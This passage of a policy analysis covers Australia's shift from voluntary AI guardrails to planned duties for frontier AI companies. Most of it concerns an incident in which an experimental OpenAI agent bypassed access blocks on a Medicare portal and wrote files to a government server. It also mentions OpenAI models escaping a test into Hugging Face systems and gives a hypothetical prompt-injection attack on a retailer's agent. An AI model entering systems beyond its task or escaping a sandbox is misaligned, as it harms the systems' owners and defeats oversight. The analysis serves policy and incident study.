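- **Amend existing laws one by one.** Each regulator would apply the guardrails in its own field. This would disturb the law least, but could leave gaps and inconsistencies between fields.
- **Pass a framework law.** Parliament would define high-risk AI and the guardrails once, and existing regulators would enforce them through amended laws of their own.
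- **Pass a single AI Act.** One law would cover the whole economy, probably with a dedicated regulator.

A Senate committee on AI adoption backed the third approach in November 2024. It recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI across the economy, and it wanted the list of high-risk uses to explicitly include general-purpose models.

### Why the government dropped the proposal

The National AI Plan, the government's AI strategy, came out on 2 December 2025 without the mandatory guardrails. The government's main reason was that Australia already had suitable laws. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes "strong existing, largely technology-neutral legal frameworks" and commits the government to monitoring AI and responding to problems as they arise.

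The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, had made a stronger version of this argument in August 2025. It recommended pausing the guardrails until reviews had identified gaps in existing law, and treating AI-specific rules as a last resort. It estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade, and worried that poorly designed rules would put some of that gain at risk.

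This argument has some merit. Bias in hiring, misleading advertising and careless handling of personal data were illegal before AI, and remain so when a company uses AI to commit them. The Federal Court ordered the hotel comparison site Trivago to pay A$44.7 million under existing consumer law for misleading consumers, and the department used the case as an example in the voluntary standard. Trivago's ranking algorithm gave significant weight to the fees that booking sites paid, and the top result was often not the cheapest room.

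But some customers had already overpaid by the time the court acted. General laws mostly attach consequences to harm after it happens, and someone has to notice the harm, trace it to an AI system and bring a case. The mandatory guardrails would have required testing and a conformity assessment beforehand. These checks matter most when the victim is unlikely to know what happened, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased shortlisting system.

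Legal scholars Jake Goldenfein, Christine Parker and Kimberlee Weatherall think that leaving the law largely alone suited the plan's main goal of making Australia attractive to international investors in data centres. That would explain the timing of the reversal better than any finding that existing law was adequate, since the reviews the Productivity Commission wanted had not all been finished.

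There was also evidence that voluntary guidance changes less than it appears to. The law firm Maddocks cites the 2025 Responsible AI Index, a survey in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI performance but only 29% had implemented responsible practices. The simpler October guidance was partly meant to close this gap. The survey cannot show that a law would have done better, but its results are weak support for a decision to keep the guidance voluntary.

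### The AI Safety Institute

Ministers announced the government's new institution, the Australian AI Safety Institute, in November 2025. It has A$29.9 million in funding. Its job is to evaluate emerging AI capabilities, share information and support timely action on risks, according to the Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*.

The institute can tell a regulator that a model is dangerous, but the regulator needs a law to act on. The institute was also slow to take shape. In July 2026, Fraser (2026), a legal scholar who studies AI regulation, described its general manager's appointment as recent.

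### The return to binding rules

By then the government was already moving away from its December position. In mid-July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised national AI standards in legislation, which a new Office of AI in his department would draft. ACS, the professional body for Australian technology workers, reported in *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* that the government expected to introduce the bill in early 2027. The measures announced for it were mostly economic, including rules on data centres' energy use and on payment for creative work used by AI companies. In the Australian Government's *AI in Australia's interests*, ministers presented the standards as a way to share AI's benefits as well as keep people safe.

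The following week, ministers listed their safety priorities. According to Fraser's summary, these include a digital duty of care, more privacy reform, AI safety at work, a framework for automated government decisions, and consumer risks such as prices set through surveillance and purchases made by AI agents. The Australian Government said the list builds on work already under way. Even so, by planning new law in these five areas, it has accepted that existing law has gaps in them.

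Fraser welcomed the renewed energy. But none of these priorities was a direct rule on how the companies that build the most capable models should secure them.

That changed after OpenAI disclosed the Medicare incident in September. A joint parliamentary committee wrote to the prime minister in October with early advice. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models in return for permission to train them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). A company that trains its models elsewhere would lose nothing by refusing that access.

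OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. Reporting is probably the easiest duty for a developer to accept, because it leaves the developer free to decide how to train and test its models.

On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced a regulator and duties for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies would have to let independent evaluators examine their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and rapidly notify the government of incidents. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that they would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks.

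Several of these duties resemble the advice to developers in the October 2025 guidance, with a regulator added. Compared with the 2024 proposal, the scope has narrowed a great deal:

| | Voluntary guardrails, 2024 | Proposed mandatory guardrails, 2024 | Planned duties, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Nobody; the advice is for all developers and deployers | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
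| What triggers the duty | An organisation's own decision to adopt the standard | A high-risk use, or a highly capable general-purpose model | Being a frontier AI company in Australia; for notification, an incident |
| How security is treated | One guardrail of ten, based on the Essential Eight | One guardrail of ten, closely matching the voluntary one | A central purpose, with controls from development through deployment |
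| Penalties | None | Dependent on the legislation chosen | "Significant penalties", with criminal penalties to be considered |
| Status in December 2026 | Replaced by simpler guidance | Dropped | Announced, not yet law |

The focus on development is an improvement because a rule that applied only once a company put a product on the market would not cover an agent that goes wrong during training or testing. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had added monitoring so that staff can stop training if a model reaches the internet in a way it should not. Under the planned duties, a regulator could require such controls instead of relying on the company's word.

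The narrower scope gives less protection to people affected by ordinary AI. A bank that uses a biased model to assess home loans would probably have come under the 2024 proposal, but the 2026 duties would not cover it unless it also built frontier models. The announced security duties also include no equivalent of guardrail 7, the customer's right to challenge the decision. The July priorities may eventually provide some of these protections, but through separate laws on separate timetables.

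No company has to comply with these duties, and no regulator can impose the penalties, until parliament passes legislation, which the government plans to put forward in 2027. Their effect will depend largely on how the bill defines a frontier AI company, an independent evaluator and "rapid" notification. The criminal penalties are less certain than the rest. The rapid review of the Medicare incident recommended that the government consider them, and the government committed only to considering them when it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations.

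Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported on 24 November that the parliamentary committee had added more than 40 recommendations in its final report, including one for a new safety regulator. The inquiry and the government agree at least on the regulator.

### What ASD's advice means for a company in the meantime

ASD's advice does not bind companies, but they may find it hard to ignore if something goes wrong.

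The department's list of laws that may apply to an insecure AI system shows why. Directors have to exercise care and diligence, which includes overseeing risks from AI and data. Privacy law requires reasonable steps to protect personal information. Operators of critical infrastructure have specific duties to manage cyber risk, and the law of negligence may apply when a company fails to prevent foreseeable harm. Apart from the rules for critical infrastructure and some regulated industries, these laws rely on general terms such as "reasonable" and "foreseeable" and give little detail about what good security involves.

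Suppose a retailer gives an AI customer service agent access to its whole customer database, and an attacker extracts the records by hiding instructions in a complaint. ASD has warned against both giving agents such broad access and trusting outside text. A court or regulator would not have to treat that advice as the legal test, and the retailer might have good reasons for departing from it. But the retailer's directors could hardly argue that the risk was unknown. They would be better placed if they had considered the advice and recorded why they chose another approach. The board guidance that ASD wrote with the AICD lists questions they could start from.

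The link is tighter for financial firms because their regulators have stated their expectations explicitly. In an open letter in May 2026, ASIC told licensees to improve their security fundamentals now rather than wait for the effects of frontier AI to become clear. Digital Watch's *Australia's ASIC urges cyber resilience as frontier AI raises risk* reports that ASIC wants firms to treat cyber resilience as a core licensing obligation, not just an IT matter. The letter followed ASIC's court action against the investment firm FIIG Securities over its management of cyber risk. The law firm Corrs reads the outcome of that case as a sign that ASIC will hold licensees to account for poor cyber risk management, including where AI is involved.

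The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) had written to the banks, insurers and superannuation funds it supervises shortly before. It had examined large firms in late 2025 and found that they were struggling to keep their information security up to date with AI threats and relied too heavily on outside AI vendors. According to Claims Journal (2026), APRA promised "stronger supervisory action" and, where appropriate, enforcement against firms that fail to control AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity.

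Firms may not have the means to do everything the regulators want. Anthropic gave some of the world's largest companies early access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so they could test their own systems. Shemara Wikramanayake of the financial group Macquarie said companies without early access had to work out for themselves where they were vulnerable, according to Claims Journal. ASD's advice on patching, access and backups is useful to these companies because they can follow it without Mythos.

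Most companies hold no financial services licence from ASIC and are not regulated by APRA, so they are under less pressure to follow ASD's advice. That pressure comes mainly from directors' duties, privacy law and customer contracts. The planned frontier duties would not change this for businesses that buy AI models, because the duties would apply only to the companies that build the most capable ones.

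## How the agencies performed in the Medicare incident, and what observers concluded

The government announced its plan for binding rules on frontier AI companies after an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare. OpenAI took almost three months to tell the agency, which was slow to act on the company's email, and the news then took days to reach other parts of government. New laws for AI companies would mostly address OpenAI's delay.

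### The intrusion

The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI used for internal training and evaluation. It lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, but its task was harmless. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), OpenAI had it researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities.

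Early on 19 June 2026, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. It then got around the access blocks on the Medicare portal, retrieved public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dates the intrusion to 18 June, probably because of the time difference with the United States.

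When Albanese revealed the incident in September, he said nobody believed at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). In November he called the direct consequences minor. But the agent may have gone beyond the portal. The Guardian reported that it accessed three other systems, while *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) described three other government systems as potentially compromised.

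### What the rules required at each step

On 23 November the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Most of the dates below come from the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), but the date ASD heard about the incident comes from EconoTimes.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the rules required |
|---|---|---|
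| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | The PSPF required Services Australia to secure its systems. OpenAI had only voluntary advice on how to restrict its agents |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | No AI-specific duty to report it |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for public tip-offs | No set deadline or channel |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email | The ISM tells agencies to report cyber incidents to ASD as soon as possible |
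| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and reports to ASD's ACSC | The agency takes the ISM's reporting step, four days after finding the email |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute have all heard | The Coordinator's role covers major incidents, so much depended on whether officials saw this as one |

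The DTA's AI use policy was little help here because it covers AI that an agency chooses to use, and Services Australia had not deployed this agent. Agencies also had until December to set up the policy's processes for AI incidents.

### OpenAI's delay

Ninety-two days passed between the intrusion and the point when the Prime Minister's office knew. OpenAI accounts for 83 of them.

For up to 54 days of that period, OpenAI had no internal record of what its agent had done. It found the incident in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which suggests that its monitoring had missed the intrusion at the time or had not led anyone to act. It then knew about the incident for at least 29 days before it sent the email. A law requiring prompt notification would shorten only the second delay, unless it also required companies to monitor their agents well enough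 to notice intrusions.

Albanese said the disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). The company largely accepted the criticism. In an apology published on 29 September, it wrote, "We also should have handled our response better", and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the parliamentary AI committee in October.

OpenAI also chose a poor channel. It sent the email at 2.42am to a public address for reporting security flaws and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". It could instead have contacted ASD, where it presumably had contacts, since ASD had thanked the company in July for consulting on guidance about AI harnesses.

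Still, the email was fairly informative. In it, OpenAI explained that a model had found a way to run instructions on the server without a password, read internal files and created a test file. OpenAI also offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The Guardian later reported that the company had used AI to help write the email, and Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) repeats this. That is embarrassing for OpenAI, but the late date and the choice of inbox did more harm.

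The delay also left ASD giving advice without important information. On 24 July, it commented on the OpenAI models that had escaped a test and entered Hugging Face's systems, without knowing that another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government portal five weeks earlier. ASD did not learn of the portal breach until September.

### Services Australia's handling of the email

Services Australia's cyber security team found the email at 2.12pm on Friday 11 September, during what the documents call a "daily sweep" of the inbox. The email had arrived almost 36 hours earlier, early on Thursday morning, so a daily sweep should have caught it that day. Either the team skipped a day or someone overlooked the message.

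The team began triage that afternoon. Its "initial validation" of the flaw is dated Monday, after the weekend. Analysts at the agency's 24-hour security operations centre continued the investigation that night. On Tuesday the team confirmed the flaw with help from its penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by simulating attacks. Staff were fixing the problem and strengthening the system while they investigated.

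Whether this was too slow depends on what the agency thought it had received. Public inboxes get many mistaken or worthless reports, so it is sensible to test a claimed vulnerability before alarming others. On that view, two working days from first reading to confirmation is reasonable.

But the email also said that someone else's software had already used the flaw to read internal files and write to a government server. If that was true, it was a cyber incident, and the ISM's advice to tell ASD as soon as possible applied from Friday. The agency could have told ASD that a well-known company had made a serious but unconfirmed claim. It could also have accepted OpenAI's offer of a briefing over the weekend. Treating the message as a routine bug report probably caused a four-day delay.

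Earlier, Services Australia had evidently also failed to notice the intrusion on its own, since its staff began by checking whether the flaw existed. The Department of Home Affairs had warned agencies only a month before the break-in that frontier AI made known vulnerabilities and old systems more dangerous. Services Australia can't have had much time to replace anything after that, but the duties behind the warning were already in place.

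### How the news travelled between agencies

ASD's cyber security centre knew about the incident on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute, the Coordinator and the National Office of Cyber Security, which supports the Coordinator, learned of it on about 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email. For roughly four days, ASD had a report that the Coordinator, the official responsible for coordinating major incidents, did not have.

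Public reporting does not make clear what ASD did with the report in those four days, or whether ASD or Services Australia should have called the Coordinator. ASD may have been helping with the technical investigation. It may also have seen no urgency, because the agent had been inside a statistics portal three months earlier and nobody had found any loss of personal data.

That would have been a fair judgement by the usual measure of harm. But the case was unusual because an AI agent had turned to hacking on its own during a research task, which meant that others might be doing the same elsewhere. The AI Safety Institute was best placed to investigate this, and the Coordinator to warn other departments. If officials consider only the damage when deciding whom to tell, an early sign of a new danger can go no further than the technical staff who receive it.

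The nine days probably made little practical difference this time because the intrusion was long over, but they would matter a great deal if an agent were still active in several systems at once.

Once the news reached senior levels, staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. Albanese made it public within days in a speech to the United Nations. He also complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure.

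### The Direction and the alert

The first formal orders went to the government's own departments. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported at the end of September that departments had been ordered to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems. The order was probably Home Affairs' PSPF Direction on vulnerable legacy systems. The government also planned to retire such systems faster, according to The Queenslander's *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech* (2026).

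ASD's September alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, was for a wider audience and was not binding. Misalignment here means an AI system does things its developer or user did not intend.

The Direction deals with the kind of weakness that lets an agent into a system. The slow handling of OpenAI's email needed a separate remedy, because a department could replace every old server and still leave a warning unread in a public inbox.

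In October, international security researchers used AI to find serious flaws in a popular programming language, and several government websites went offline for urgent patching. This was consistent with ASD's July advice that organisations accept brief outages so that they can make repairs quickly. Taking an exposed website down for a short time is better than leaving it open to attack.

### The rapid review

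The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review of the government's arrangements. According to PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, dated 24 September, it worked with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, ASD, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. The government's later account also lists the Office of AI.

The review covered five subjects:

- reporting requirements for AI-driven cyber incidents and related safety incidents;
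- the roles of government bodies, how they share information and how they escalate a problem;
- what AI companies must tell the government, and how they should cooperate during an incident;
- whether existing laws, penalties and enforcement are adequate;
- ways to strengthen government networks against AI.

The review covered the right subjects, and its participants knew the events well, but several of them were reviewing their own conduct. Services Australia had an interest in how the review described its inbox, and ASD had an interest in how it described the days after 15 September. An outside reviewer would have been slower but could have judged both agencies more freely.

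On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It did not publish the findings or the full report, and Albanese suggested that this was for national security reasons. Secrecy makes sense for details of the flaw or of government networks, but it is harder to see why it should cover who told whom and when, particularly since the government tabled much of the relevant correspondence two weeks later.

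These recommendations have the most to do with reporting and the roles of agencies:

| Recommendation | What it would change |
|---|---|
| Recommendation 3: consider mandatory AI safety reporting with time limits | Companies might have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents that agents cause |
| Recommendation 4: explore ways to support timely reports of incidents and near misses | Developers and others might get protections similar to those for organisations that voluntarily tell the government about a cyber incident |
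| Recommendation 8: consider criminal law reform | The Attorney-General's Department would examine penalties for egregious non-compliance and a "failure to prevent" offence |
| Consider the AI Safety Institute's capacity | The institute might get more means for technical research and testing |
| Review national crisis plans | The agencies responsible would report by the end of 2026 on how AI affects the hazards in their plans |

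EconoTimes points out that none of this creates a duty by itself. The first three are only requests that officials consider or explore something. Ministers went further the same day by promising a regulator and a legal duty for frontier AI companies to notify the government rapidly.

Recommendations 4 and 8 could work against each other. OpenAI discovered this incident by reviewing its own records, and companies may search less thoroughly if they fear prosecution for what they find. Some legal protection would give them more reason to search and to report early. A law could reconcile the two recommendations by protecting prompt reports and punishing concealment, but whether it works will depend on the details.

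Under the proposed offence, a developer could be guilty if its model did harm and the developer had not taken "reasonable steps" to prevent it. ASD's advice could become much more important under such a law, because a court would need some idea of what steps are reasonable. ASD published guidance on securing AI test environments two days after the recommendations came out.

Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke defended the idea, saying nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The Guardian reported that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties over the incident. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether that was because the company had not technically broken the law. AI researcher Toby Walsh thinks AI companies are too rich for fines to deter them, so Walsh wants the people in charge to be criminally liable.

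Some recommendations address the agencies' own weaknesses, calling for AI training for staff, stronger basic defences and fewer government systems reachable from the internet. The last would help in many cases, but a portal that publishes Medicare statistics has to be online, so the better protection there is to keep non-public files elsewhere.

### Did Australia lack an early warning system?

Abigail Bradshaw, the head of ASD, said in September that Australia lacked an early warning system for AI. The events largely support this. No Australian body knew about the intrusion until the company responsible chose to report it, and no rule required the company to report it by a particular date.

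ASD issued more than 4,400 warnings about other threats in the last year it has reported on, an 80% rise, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). But it can only warn others about what it knows, and in this case the evidence was in OpenAI's records.

Bradshaw's diagnosis leaves out how the government handled the warning after it arrived. OpenAI's email came very late, and the government then took nine days to get it to everyone who needed it. If companies must report more incidents in future, agencies will receive more of these warnings, and delays in passing them on will matter more.

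### Scattered responsibility or useful specialisation?

Some critics think the wider system is the problem. Jha (2026), in *What does the OpenAI Medicare hack reveal about Australia's cyber security?*, asked who is responsible for keeping government systems secure. Services Australia was formally responsible for its own portal under the PSPF. It is less clear who was responsible for noticing that the incident mattered beyond Services Australia, and the critics have a stronger case on this point. At least four bodies had some claim to that job, and three of them did not hear about the incident for nine days.

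Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, described gaps in both cyber defences and oversight, and reported experts' calls for stronger AI regulation. The events support both criticisms, since better defences might have kept the agent out and better oversight might have brought news of the incident sooner.

Strategic Analysis Australia's *Australia’s AI complacency* made a broader complaint before the incident became public. It dismissed the new office in the Prime Minister's department as "bringing coordination for everyone" in place of credible policy, and argued that AI was undermining ASD's ability to protect Australia's secrets. The September delays suggest that coordination matters more than the paper allowed. Services Australia had people who could confirm the flaw, and ASD had expertise in responding to intrusions, but they and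 the other agencies did not communicate promptly. Still, the paper is right that a coordinating office cannot replace secure systems, and having one in the Prime Minister's department did not get the news there quickly.

The government has defended specialised agencies by arguing that AI affects every field differently. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, under the government's 2025 plan the health department reviews AI in healthcare, the medicines regulator reviews AI in medical devices and the Attorney-General's Department handles copyright. The Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) kept existing laws as the foundation and called for coordination to promote "clarity, certainty and coherence".

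Specialisation makes sense for those subjects. A medical device regulator knows far more than a general AI office about how a faulty scan can hurt a patient. The Medicare incident, by contrast, involved a health statistics service, a foreign AI company's training methods, a computer intrusion and possibly the criminal law. Specialist agencies can handle a case like that only if the first one to hear about it knows which others to contact.

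Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles gave the most confident defence, saying the review's report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections" and that the agencies in charge were among the world's best, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has not released the report, so outsiders can't check his account against it, and the public evidence is less favourable. Most federal entities still fell short of the required Essential Eight level in 2025, and Services Australia learned of the intrusion from OpenAI, the intruder's developer.

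Prins Ralson, chief executive of ACS, asked where the government's plans accounted for the people who would test models and investigate serious incidents, and how anyone would know they were capable. ACS, which publishes Information Age, has an interest in the answer because it is a professional body for technology workers. But the question is a good one, because the government wants the AI Safety Institute to assess models independently, and the review has only just asked the institute to consider what capacity it needs.

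A single reporting address for AI companies, with a duty officer who tells ASD, the Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute on the same day, could have saved most of the nine days. Merging the specialist bodies into one AI agency would not have made anyone read Services Australia's inbox sooner. The government could set up the address and duty officer without waiting for the 2027 legislation.
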